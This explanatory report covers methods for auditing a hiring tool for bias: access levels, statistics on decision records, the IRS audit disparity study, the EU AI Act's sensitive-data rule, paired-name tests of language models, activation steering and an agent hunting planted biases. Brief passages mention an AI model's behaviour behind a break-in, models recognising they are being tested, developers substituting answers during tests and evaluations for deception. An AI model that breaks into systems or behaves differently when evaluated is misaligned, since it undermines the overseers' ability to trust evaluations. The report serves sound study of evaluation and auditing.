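Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will have six weeks from early December to assess the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Its staff can query a handful of models, read the models' unedited reasoning, and see selected internal tests and many past transcripts. Transluce describes this as "not comparable" to an employee's access. OpenAI must approve these staff and any requests for more access, and it may ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about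 models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Several of the terms protect the assessor's independence. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing and facilities. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will receive the unredacted findings.

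Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research may also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. It had argued for such access in September, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Its argument was that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose long before the model was finished, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it.

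NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and that many safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of this. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short, but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do it. Publication had also been contentious. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings might reveal trade secrets.

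An auditor of the hiring tool could borrow several of these terms, especially the right to report what the developer refused to show. The auditor would also need an agreement with the employer, which holds some operational records that would not be available at the developer's office.

### Choosing the access for a question

If an auditor and a developer agree on the question before they negotiate access, the auditor can save time and the developer can protect more of its secrets. The table lists the least access an auditor would normally need to answer each question about the hiring tool. Except in the row on substituted answers, these minimums apply when the developer's answers and documents are genuine. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their access and methods, because readers need this information to interpret the result. For example, finding no gap after 100 queries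 is much weaker evidence that none exists than finding no gap after 2,000.

| Audit question | Minimum access | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool select A and B at different rates? | Black-box | Many realistic applications from each group |
| Does it select qualified people from A and B equally often? | Black-box | Applications with a known group and an independent judgement of who is qualified |
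| Did it reject people from B narrowly or by a wide margin? | Grey-box: the scores | The cut-off for each decision |
| Did the developer substitute answers during the test? | Grey-box: scores and activations for each answer | About 100 queries or more, and a detector tested on similar models |
| Is a language model inside the tool lying? | Grey-box: at least one hidden layer | Known examples of the same kind of lie |
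| Can rare combinations of entries make the tool fail badly? | White-box, including gradients | Specialist staff and enough computing power for a long search |
| Did the data, the labels or the features cause the gap? | Outside-the-box: training data, code and labelling instructions | Someone able to retrain the model with one thing changed |
| What happened to last year's applicants? | Operational records | The employer's cooperation, and a lawful way to link decisions to groups |

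## Detecting bias from records of decisions

If the hiring tool turned away too many people from group B last year, the employer and the developer already have the evidence in their records, though usually not in one place. To find the bias, someone has to combine the records of what the tool decided, how the applicants turned out and which group each belonged to. Tests with pairs of invented applications don't need these records, but they can't show what happened to the real applicants.

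| Step | What it requires | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the harm and the measure | Knowledge of what an error costs an applicant, and any standard that applies | Operator; an auditor takes the measure from its standard |
| Collect the decisions | The decision on every applicant, with the job and the tool's version | Whoever runs the tool |
| Collect the outcomes | Interview results, later performance and some judgement of the people rejected | Operator |
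| Collect the protected attributes | Each applicant's group | Operator, if it asked |
| Compute the gaps and their uncertainty | All these records, linked person by person | Nobody, until one party can lawfully join them |
| Look at combinations of groups | Enough people in each combination | Often only someone who can pool several operators' records |

Choosing the measure comes first because it determines which records to collect. An employer worried that the tool turns away capable people needs records of outcomes as well as decisions. The order also matters because an employer that chose the measure after seeing the results could pick precision, on which B looks slightly better off than A.

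The records must include everyone who applied. If a filter discards some applications before the tool scores the rest, and the log starts with the scores, any bias in the filter will be missing from the log. Results from different versions should be kept separate, because an average over versions 1.0 and 1.1 would hide the fall in B's true positive rate.

### How certain a gap is

The tool selected 400 of 1,000 applicants from A and 56 of 200 from B, a gap of 12 percentage points. The employer has records of every applicant, so the gap for last year is exact. The uncertainty is about whether the tool tends to favour A or whether last year's applicants happened to produce the difference. The usual estimate starts from the standard error of the gap, where *p* is a group's selection rate and *n* its number of applicants:

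standard error = √( *p*A(1 − *p*A) ÷ *n*A + *p*B(1 − *p*B) ÷ *n*B )

The standard error of the gap is √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 1,000 + 0.28 × 0.72 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 12-point gap, from about 5 to 19 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but its size remains uncertain.

With only 50 applicants from B and the same selection rates, the interval would run from about −1 to 25 points. The employer could not rule out chance as the explanation for the gap, but it also could not conclude that the tool was fair, because a gap of 25 points would fit the records as well as no gap. More applicants from A would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 12 points, the employer would need roughly 130 applicants from B alongside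 its 1,000 from A.

Checking combinations of groups leaves fewer people in each group and requires more comparisons, so more gaps will appear by chance. An employer that makes 20 independent comparisons, by sex, age, disability and so on, has about a 64% chance of finding at least one gap outside the 95% range even if the tool treats everyone alike. To guard against such false alarms, the employer can list the combinations that matter before looking at the results, and check any surprising gap on the next year's applicants. Ignoring small groups would also avoid the false alarms, but it would miss real harm to the people in them.

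### Outcomes for people the tool rejected

In practice, an employer would know at most that 50 of the 56 people it selected from B were qualified, but not how many of the 144 people it rejected were. If none of the 144 were qualified, the true positive rate for B was 100%. If all of them were, it was 50 out of 194, or 26%. For A, the same reasoning gives a range from 37% to 100%. Because the ranges overlap, these records don't show which group the tool treated worse by this measure.

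An employer's hiring decisions determine whose job performance anyone observes, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. More records of the same kind don't solve it. The employer has to find out how some of the people it rejected would have performed, and it should choose them at random. People who scored just under the cut-off are probably better than the typical rejected applicant, so sampling only them would probably overstate how well rejected applicants would have performed.

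Suppose the employer interviews 60 randomly chosen rejected applicants from each group and finds that 15 from A and 21 from B are qualified. Scaled up to all the rejected applicants, that makes about 150 qualified people from A and 50 from B. The estimated true positive rates are then 350 out of 500 (70%) for A and 50 out of 100 (50%) for B, the same as in the full example. The estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of about 62% to 80% for A and 44% to 57% for B, but they are evidence of a gap, which the range available before the 120 interviews was not.

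The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), does something similar. It mostly audits people whose tax returns look suspicious, but each year it also audits about 14,000 randomly selected returns almost line by line, to learn how much tax people underreport.

Recorded outcomes can also be wrong more often for one group than another. *Tax Enforcement*, a 2024 report from the US Government Accountability Office, gives an example. The IRS judged its audits partly by how many ended without a change to the tax due, and it counted an audit as a change if the person never answered its letters. IRS officials said that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. Because the agency used past results to plan new audits, it could end up choosing the kinds of returns whose filers don't answer letters instead of those with confirmed errors. An employer would make the same mistake if it recorded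 everyone who missed a telephone interview as unqualified.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

The simplest way to find out which groups people belong to is to ask them, but many don't answer. In Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts*, the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says response rates fell sharply at some agencies that made questions about race voluntary.

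Missing answers distort the comparison most when the decision affects who answers. Suppose the employer asks after announcing its choices, and everyone in A answers. In B, 50 of the 56 selected people answer, but only 72 of the 144 rejected people do. The selection rate among those in B who answered is 50 of 122, or 41%, which hides the gap between the groups. The employer can avoid this error by asking people when they apply and keeping their answers from recruiters.

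Another way is to link the records to a source that already contains the attribute. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) matched tax returns to North Carolina's voter register, where most people had stated their race. They found a unique match by name and address for 47% of taxpayers, about 2.5 million people. Linking leaves out people who have moved, who share a name with a neighbour or who never registered to vote, and they may differ from the rest. The researchers reweighted the matched people to resemble the US population, but only on characteristics they could observe.

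The third way is to estimate the probability that someone belongs to a group from their name and address. Suppose 12% of a population is Black, and a person's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname twice as common and the neighbourhood four times as common. The starting odds that the person is Black are 0.12 to 0.88. Multiplying them by 3, 2 and 4 gives odds of about 3.3 to 1, or a probability of 77%. The multiplication assumes that first name, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably false. The method also needs public tables of names and neighbourhoods by race, and it can't reveal a disability.

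Even perfectly accurate probabilities of group membership can give a wrong estimate of the gap between two groups' selection rates. Suppose the employer never recorded groups, but can use names and addresses to divide its 1,200 applicants into two sets. The first set has 1,000 people, each with a 10% chance of being from B, and the second has 200 people, each with a 50% chance, so each set includes 100 people from B. If the tool selects 40% of A and 28% of B in each set, it selects 38.8% of the first set and 34% of the second.

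One method counts each person partly towards each group, so someone with a 10% chance of being from B counts as a tenth of a B applicant. This gives selection rates of 38.3% for A and 36.4% for B, a gap of 2 points instead of 12, because many people count partly towards the wrong group. A second method fits a straight line relating the selection rate to the chance of being from B. The rate falls by 4.8 points as that chance rises by 40 points, so it would fall by 12 points as the chance rose from 0% to 100%.

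The line gives the right answer here only because names and addresses make no other difference to selection. If the tool also marked down everyone from a poorer district where B is more common, the line would attribute too much of that penalty to group membership and overstate the gap. Elzayn and colleagues derived the error of each method:

weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(*Y*, *B* | *b*)] ÷ Var(*B*)

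line gap = true gap + E[Cov(*Y*, *b* | *B*)] ÷ Var(*b*)

*Y* is the decision, *B* is actual group membership and *b* is the estimated probability of membership. The first covariance measures how decisions vary with actual group membership among people with the same estimated probability, and the second measures how they vary with estimated probability among people in the same group. If both covariances have the same sign, the true gap lies between the two estimates. An analyst therefore needs to know the actual group membership of at least a sample of people to check the signs and the accuracy of the probabilities.

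### Racial disparities in US tax audits

Elzayn and colleagues developed this approach to find out whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers' returns more often than other people's. Tax returns are private and the IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, so outsiders could do little more than compare audit rates between counties. According to Stanford HAI (2023), Stanford University's AI institute, that changed after President Biden ordered federal agencies in 2021 to assess how their programmes affected racial equity, and Treasury Department economists then worked with a Stanford team.

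The team got anonymised records of about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits, plus 71,878 of the random audits from 2010 to 2014. The IRS also told the researchers how it selected returns, on the condition that they not publish anything that would help people avoid an audit. Treasury economists carried out the steps that required names and addresses, separately from the main analysis. Two of the eight authors worked for the IRS or the Treasury.

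The IRS doesn't record race, so the team estimated it from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood (typically 600 to 3,000 people). At least one of the three was missing for 27% of returns. In the North Carolina sample, both covariances were positive, so one method gave a lower limit on the gap and the other gave an upper limit.

The audit rate for Black taxpayers was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points higher than for other taxpayers, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high. With so many returns, the ordinary 95% confidence interval around the lower figure was only about a hundredth of a percentage point wide. Nearly all the uncertainty came from not knowing taxpayers' race, and more returns would not have reduced it. The results were similar for four other years between 2010 and 2018 and with several other ways of estimating race.

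Most of the racial gap in audit rates was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and moderate incomes. The IRS audited EITC claimants more than four times as often as other people, and Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the credit. But their higher rate of claiming explained only about a fifth of the gap in the main calculation. Among claimants alone, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other taxpayers. The gap was widest for unmarried men who claimed dependents, at more than 4 percentage points by the lower estimate.

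### The choice that drove the gap

The IRS's main program for selecting EITC returns was automatic and did not use race. Black claimants faced more audits than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax, so underreporting alone did not explain the difference in audits. The researchers suspected that the disparity came from what the program was designed to find. Public documents described its purpose as finding people who were not entitled to refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. A program could instead look for the largest total of unpaid tax, whatever the cause.

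To compare these targets, the team simulated different ways of choosing 1.45% of EITC claimants, the share the IRS audited. It used the random audits, which showed what an audit of each return would have found. Some simulations ranked returns by the true amounts, which no agency could know in advance, and others by a model's predictions. The table gives the resulting audit rates, with race estimated by the weighted method.

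| How returns are selected | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total of underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total of underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reversed the gap. The largest amounts of unpaid tax came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. Mistakes about which children a person could claim were more common among Black claimants, perhaps partly because the rules fit unmarried couples badly. These mistakes lead to large overclaims of credits, so they are likely to be caught by a program that targets overclaims.

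The target doesn't account for the whole gap. Selecting for overclaims with perfect knowledge would have produced a gap of 1.1 points, but the actual gap was 2.0. Part of the rest may come from poor data, since the birth records of children claimed by Black taxpayers were more likely to lack the father's details. The team could not publish a detailed analysis of the real selection program, so the case against the target rests partly on how closely the simulated search for overclaims reproduced the real audit rates. This evidence is strong but indirect.

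With a different target, the share of audited EITC returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%. These returns cost about $370 each to audit, compared with $23 for others. The extra unpaid tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but with its existing staff the IRS would probably have to audit fewer people. The simulations leave out other aims, such as deterring false claims.

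### What the IRS did

In September 2023 the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel (2023), told Congress that the agency's own work had confirmed the study's general findings. In a letter four months earlier, he had said only that Black taxpayers "may be" audited more than their share of the population would suggest. The IRS would carry out far fewer postal audits of people who claimed refundable credits, change how its risk scores used information about where children lived, and test two other ways of selecting returns. The study was not the only reason for these changes, since Werfel (2023) said in *Prepared Remarks* that the agency had developed the new scoring between 2020 and 2022, before the study appeared.

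The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) found that the main division responsible began 86,521 EITC audits in the 2024 financial year, 53% fewer than the 183,607 of the year before (*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*, 2025). This fall alone doesn't show that selection became fairer. Halving the audits of every group halves the percentage-point gap between their audit rates but leaves the ratio between those rates unchanged.

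The new scoring and the two pilots could change the ratio. One pilot tests a machine-learning model for detecting ineligible claims. The other selects returns with doubtful business expenses, which is closer to what the study proposed. When TIGTA reported in May 2025, neither pilot had produced results. The IRS intended to estimate the race of audited taxpayers once most of the audits had closed, but had set no goal for reducing the gap. It agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year. It had also filled in many of the missing details about parents with help from the Social Security Administration, though fathers' details were still missing more often for Black and Hispanic claimants than for white ones.

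Political support for the work had weakened by then. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025) reported that President Trump's order against diversity programmes had closed the Treasury's Equity Hub and probably stalled efforts to fix the bias. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, which helps people in disputes with the IRS, had planned to compare its own cases across demographic groups, but its leaders decided not to, according to the service's *Determine Whether TAS Case Receipts and Outcomes Are Consistent*.

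### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

In Europe, an employer that wants to compare ethnic groups needs a legal basis for handling data on ethnicity. EU data protection law gives special protection to data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade-union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, and to genetic data and biometric data that identifies people. Sex and age are not on the list, so an employer can compare men and women without special permission, although the ordinary rules still apply.

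The EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, which the July 2026 amendments added, allows developers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases, as far as this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions as well as the ordinary rules:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical measures limit any reuse of the data and protect it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
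3. Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the developer controls and documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. The developer's records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

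The article's second paragraph extends the permission to operators of high-risk systems, and to developers and operators of all other AI systems and models. They must meet the same conditions, and the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

The fourth condition affects who can do the calculation. If the employer holds applicants' ethnicity and the developer holds their scores, the developer should send the scores to the employer, not the reverse. The article doesn't mention outside auditors, but an auditor could avoid the difficulty by receiving only the totals for each group. The fifth condition makes it harder to check whether a correction has lasted, because the employer may have to collect the data again from new applicants.

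In the preamble to the amendments, the European Union justifies the wider rule by arguing that finding and correcting bias is a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination. The earlier rule covered only developers of high-risk systems, but bias can also arise in other systems, such as tools that assess applications for public permits and licences. The permission applies well before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, so that developers can lawfully prepare for them.

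The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor worried about how far the permission would reach. In their January 2026 joint opinion on the proposal, they wanted processing to remain limited to what was strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards (National Law Review, *EDPB-EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation*, 2026). The final text keeps the strict necessity test and applies all six conditions to everyone. Its scope is still very broad, since the second paragraph can apply to any AI system, so the protection depends on how strictly regulators interpret "strictly necessary".

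The second paragraph of Article 4a expressly creates no duty to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems will have such a duty under Article 10 of the Act, but an employer that uses the hiring tool gets only a permission. If the employer never asks applicants about their ethnicity, it will not break Article 4a, but nobody will be able to calculate the gap directly from its records.

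## Detecting bias by testing the model

An auditor can look for bias without records of real applicants by using a paired-input test. The auditor sends the system two invented applications that differ only in a cue to the applicant's group, such as a name, and compares the decisions. Economists used this method on human employers long before anyone used it on AI. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites one such experiment with more than 83,000 invented applications, in which a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of hearing from the employer by 2.1 percentage points.

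### A pair of applications

Suppose the developer had built the hiring tool on a language model that reads whole applications. The auditor might send it this text:

> You are screening applicants for an office job. Decide whether to invite this person to an interview. Answer only yes or no.
>
> Name: Emily Walsh. Education: business diploma, 2016. Experience: office assistant, 2016–2019; payroll clerk, 2020–2024. Skills test: 78 out of 100.

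The second input is the same except that the name is Lakisha Washington, which most Americans would take for a Black woman's name. The auditor could test pronouns by putting "she/her" or "he/him" after a name that suits either sex, and dialect by rewriting the covering letter in another dialect without changing its meaning.

One pair proves little, so the auditor repeats this with many applications and many names. Suppose 1,000 pairs gave these invented results:

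| Tool's decisions | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Invite both | 380 |
| Reject both | 560 |
| Invite only the applicant with the white name | 45 |
| Invite only the applicant with the Black name | 15 |

The gap is (45 − 15) ÷ 1,000, or 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 4.5. Comparing two separate sets of 1,000 applicants with the same two selection rates would have given an interval from about −1.3 to 7.3. Pairing makes the estimate more precise because both applicants in a pair have the same qualifications.

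The auditor assigns the names, so the test needs no sensitive data about real people. It also needs no outcomes, since nobody has to judge who was qualified. But real applicants from two groups differ in more than their names. In the invented datasheet, the developer removed names before training, so changing the name would not affect the results of version 1.1 of the tool. It would pass the test even though it selects 70% of qualified applicants from A and 50% from B. The auditor could instead change the longest gap in employment to see how much that feature matters, but would still need records of how often people in B have such gaps to know how much it disadvantages the group.

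### Recent tests in hiring

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a name test on 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a telephone interview.

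The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points. It chose only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Most of the newer models also favoured women.

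Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in the later stages of training reversed the bias. That is plausible, but only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, so the study can't show that older models in general favoured white applicants.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and found even less. They changed only the names in job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. On yes-or-no decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 points, with an interval that included zero. To check that their ranking test could detect bias, they planted differences of known size in the results. The test measured a planted difference of 0.5 places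 in the ranking almost exactly, but couldn't reliably distinguish a difference of 0.1 places from zero.

Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so an auditor needs to send each input several times and count the changes. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) cite a study in which six medical models changed their decision in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeats of an identical prompt. If a new name changes 10% of decisions and repeating the prompt also changes 10%, the auditor has no evidence that the name matters. Young and Matthews also recommend testing several names per group. With only one name per group, an auditor can't tell a reaction to "Lakisha" from a reaction to Black names in general.

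Their own tests found no racial or sex difference in pain treatment that remained after statistical correction across all the models. The choice of model and settings had a far larger effect. The same white male patients received the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another. An auditor therefore has to test the configuration the operator uses.

### Why the choice of cue changes the result

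The result of a bias test can depend on how the test signals the user's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four cues to a user's race: a first name, African American dialect, an earlier conversation and an outright statement. The researchers sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, legal or salary advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured. An auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about a third of the time.

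One reason is that a model may not pick up the cue. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified 99% of users as Black when the prompt said they were, but only 9% to 36% when they had typically Black names, depending on the list of names. Cues also carry other information. Dialect changes the grammar and reading level of a request, and names suggest social class as well as race, as *AgentFairBench* (2026) points out. One of the three models, OLMo2, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet it had the largest differences between dialect and standard English. It may have been responding to writing style rather than race, but people who write in dialect are affected either way.

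Keita and colleagues tried to separate the effect of gendered wording from that of names, titles and pronouns. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary for each. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1% to 3%. But the versions also differed in wording, with men described as "decisive", for example, and women as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers combined male names with the feminine wording and female names with the masculine wording. The masculine wording raised the salary estimates in all eight combinations of four models and two recruiter roles. The male name, title and pronouns raised them significantly in only four.

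The bias a test finds can also depend on which decision the auditor asks the model to make. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women for interviews, while all five models in the salary test favoured men. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which adding realistic context to hiring prompts produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, despite instructions to avoid bias.

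Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for the names, and the models tied them every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described about 89% of these requests as tests of bias or fairness. But they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties might reflect identical qualifications. In a disguised version of the test, the applicants' qualifications also varied, and names and qualifications balanced out only over many requests. The models said without being asked that it was a fairness test 2% of the time.

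Different tests can easily disagree because there are so many choices to make in designing them. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten testing methods on ten models and found that the methods generally didn't agree on which models were the most biased. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that people really give and reporting the result for each cue, because an average could hide opposite effects.

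### Moving a model's internal sense of gender or race

An auditor with white-box access can try to avoid having to choose a cue by changing how the model represents the person. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) does this with activation steering, altering the model's activations and checking whether its decision changes. This tests whether the model uses gender or race in the decision, since it can represent them without using them.

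One can treat the activations at one layer of a language model as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The method assumes that a concept such as gender corresponds to a straight line through that space. It has four steps:

1. Find the direction. The researchers ran the model on sentences with masculine, feminine or neutral associations and calculated how strongly the model linked each to women or men. They averaged the activations, giving more weight to sentences with stronger links, and took the difference between the feminine and masculine averages. For race, they used texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. Held-out sentences helped them choose the layer.
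2. Neutralise it. They removed explicit mentions of gender or race from the test input where there were any. They then measured how far the input's activations still lay along the direction, compared with neutral sentences, and subtracted that amount.
3. Move along it. They added the direction back in 11 amounts, from strongly masculine to strongly feminine, or from white to Black.
4. Measure the slope. They recorded the model's decision at each amount and fitted a straight line.

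The second and third steps together are

*h*′ = *h* − *ρu* + *λv*

where *h* is the original activations, *u* is the direction with a length of 1, and *ρ* is how far *h* lies along it from the neutral point. The vector *v* is the same direction, rescaled so that values of *λ* from −1 to 1 cover roughly the range of gender or race associations that the model showed on the held-out sentences. If the predicted chance of bad credit were 45% at *λ* = −1, 40% at 0 and 35% at 1, the slope would be −5 percentage points.

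Cyberey and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on 1,000 loan applicants. When they changed only the stated gender, the predicted chance of bad credit differed by 0.7 points. The internal test gave a slope of 5.1 points, with men rated the worse risk. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the slope covers half the distance from the masculine end to the feminine end, while the 0.7-point gap covers the whole difference between the two inputs.

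On university admissions and medical questions, most models showed differences of less than 1 percentage point by either test. The results of the two tests differed most on a task in which the model decided whether to convict a defendant based on a single quoted remark. One test varied whether the remark was in African American or mainstream English, and the other stated the speaker's race in the prompt. The table gives the scores in percentage points, where a positive score means more convictions for Black defendants.

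| Model | Paired test: dialect | Paired test: stated race | Internal test: direction from dialect texts | Internal test: direction from texts about racial identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | +3.2 | +2.7 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | +6.6 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | +2.3 | +1.8 |
| Saul-7B | +2.9 | −14.7 | +19.7 | +4.6 |

Paired tests of Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, produced slightly more convictions for speakers of African American dialect but far fewer for people whom the prompt called Black. (The paper's text puts the dialect gap at about 2.5 points, not 2.9.) Young and Matthews suggest that such conflicts may arise because developers train models to respond carefully to explicit mentions of race. The internal test gave a positive score with both directions, but the score fell from about 20 to 5 when the researchers derived the direction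 from different texts. They think this is because the two directions came from different layers and had different scales. The sign of an internal score may therefore be more reliable than its size.

### Does internal sensitivity affect real decisions?

Altering a model's activations could push it into states that ordinary text never produces. A steep slope in this test therefore does not necessarily mean that any applicant gets a worse decision.

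Cyberey and colleagues checked this on the credit task by adding first names to the profiles without stating gender. In all four models they tested, profiles with more feminine names received a lower predicted chance of bad credit. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 4.3 points with names given almost exclusively to one sex, close to the internal score of 5.1. It shrank to 0.5 points when they included names that both sexes often share. For the finance model Fin-Llama3, the earlier test with stated gender had suggested a bias against women, but the name test and the internal test both suggested a bias against men.

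They also checked whether steering affected anything else. For each feature, such as credit history, they calculated how much of the variation in the model's predictions it explained. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding names changed them by up to 0.07.

This is good evidence that the internal test found a real sensitivity to gender in credit decisions. It also shows that an auditor with only query access could have found it with names instead of the word "female". The evidence on race and convictions is much weaker. For three of the four models in the table, both paired tests found fewer convictions for Black defendants, while the internal test pointed to more. The researchers didn't run a check like the names test on this task. They note that the models often linked a dialect text to a different group from its label, so the direction may not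 represent race as people understand it. I would not use these scores to predict how the models would treat real defendants.

### An AI agent searches for planted biases

Both kinds of test start from an attribute the auditor has chosen. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, studied the harder case where the auditor doesn't know what to look for. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to answer medical questions, each with one of three biases, and kept the 163 that had learned their bias well enough. Of these, 61 favoured low doses for Asian patients, 59 favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, and 43 favoured aggressive treatment for young people.

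An AI agent then investigated each model. It saw ten of the model's answers and could ask its own questions, with a limit of 15 turns. Another AI model scored the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5. In some runs the agent also had one of three tools for working with the model's internals. Two turned activations into readable words or labelled features. The third steered the model towards honesty, which is different from the gender or race test above.

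The agent did best on race and worst on age. All three tools helped it find the racial bias, but steering lowered its average score for age by 0.21. In one age-biased model, the steered answer mentioned lithium, a drug the patient had never taken. The agent concluded that the model was biased towards prescribing lithium for bipolar disorder, and it never tested for age bias. It scored 3.1 on this model without steering and 1.0 with it.

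Without internal tools, the agent's success depended heavily on how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. Models with the racial bias mentioned it in 79% of their biased answers, compared with 44% for gender and 9% for age. The correlation between a model's rate and the agent's score was 0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Much of this may come from differences between the three biases, since race had the highest rate and score, and age the lowest.

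The agent was not very persistent, using an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns when it didn't have the tools. Wang and colleagues also planted the biases themselves, and models that learn a bias from ordinary training data may reveal it more easily or less easily than the models they tested.

### When queries are enough

Queries are often enough for an auditor who knows which attribute to test. To count as age-biased in the experiment, a model had to choose the aggressive treatment in at least 60% of cases with a young patient and at most 30% of matching cases without one. A paired test on age would have found a gap that large with a few dozen pairs. The agent missed the gap in many models because it had no particular reason to test age. This fits the finding by Goyal, Cen and Ho that more queries help more than deeper access for measuring a gap.

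Queries also test the whole system. If the hiring tool removes names or filters out incomplete applications before the model sees them, a paired test includes the effect of those steps, while steering the model alone does not.

Access to internals is most useful when nobody can list the relevant cues, or when different cues give contradictory results, as they did for Saul-7B. Testing the internals requires the model's weights, specialist staff and a separate direction for each attribute in each model, so a small employer is unlikely to do it. A developer can do it much more easily, and may later use the same directions to try to remove the bias. If steering changes the decisions, the auditor should then look for realistic job applications that have the same effect, as Cyberey and colleagues did with names. Until someone finds such applications, a high internal score justifies further testing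 but doesn't establish that the tool treats applicants unfairly.

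## Explaining where a bias comes from

Records and paired tests can establish that the hiring tool selects 40% of applicants from group A and 28% from group B, but not why. "Why" can mean three things. A rejected applicant wants to know which features led to her rejection. An auditor may want to know which features produce the 12-point difference between the groups. The developer has to repair the tool, so it needs to know which of its choices caused the difference.

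The answers can be very different. A 14-month employment gap may fully explain one rejection, but if such gaps are equally common in A and B, they probably contribute little to the difference between the groups. A developer that knows employment gaps produce the difference still doesn't know which of its own choices is at fault.

| Question | Method | Minimum access |
|---|---|---|
| Which features produced this decision? | Feature attribution: change the applicant's features and see how the score moves | Grey-box: scores for altered applications |
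| Which features produce the difference between groups? | Neutralise each feature for everyone and measure the difference again | Black-box, with realistic applications from each group |
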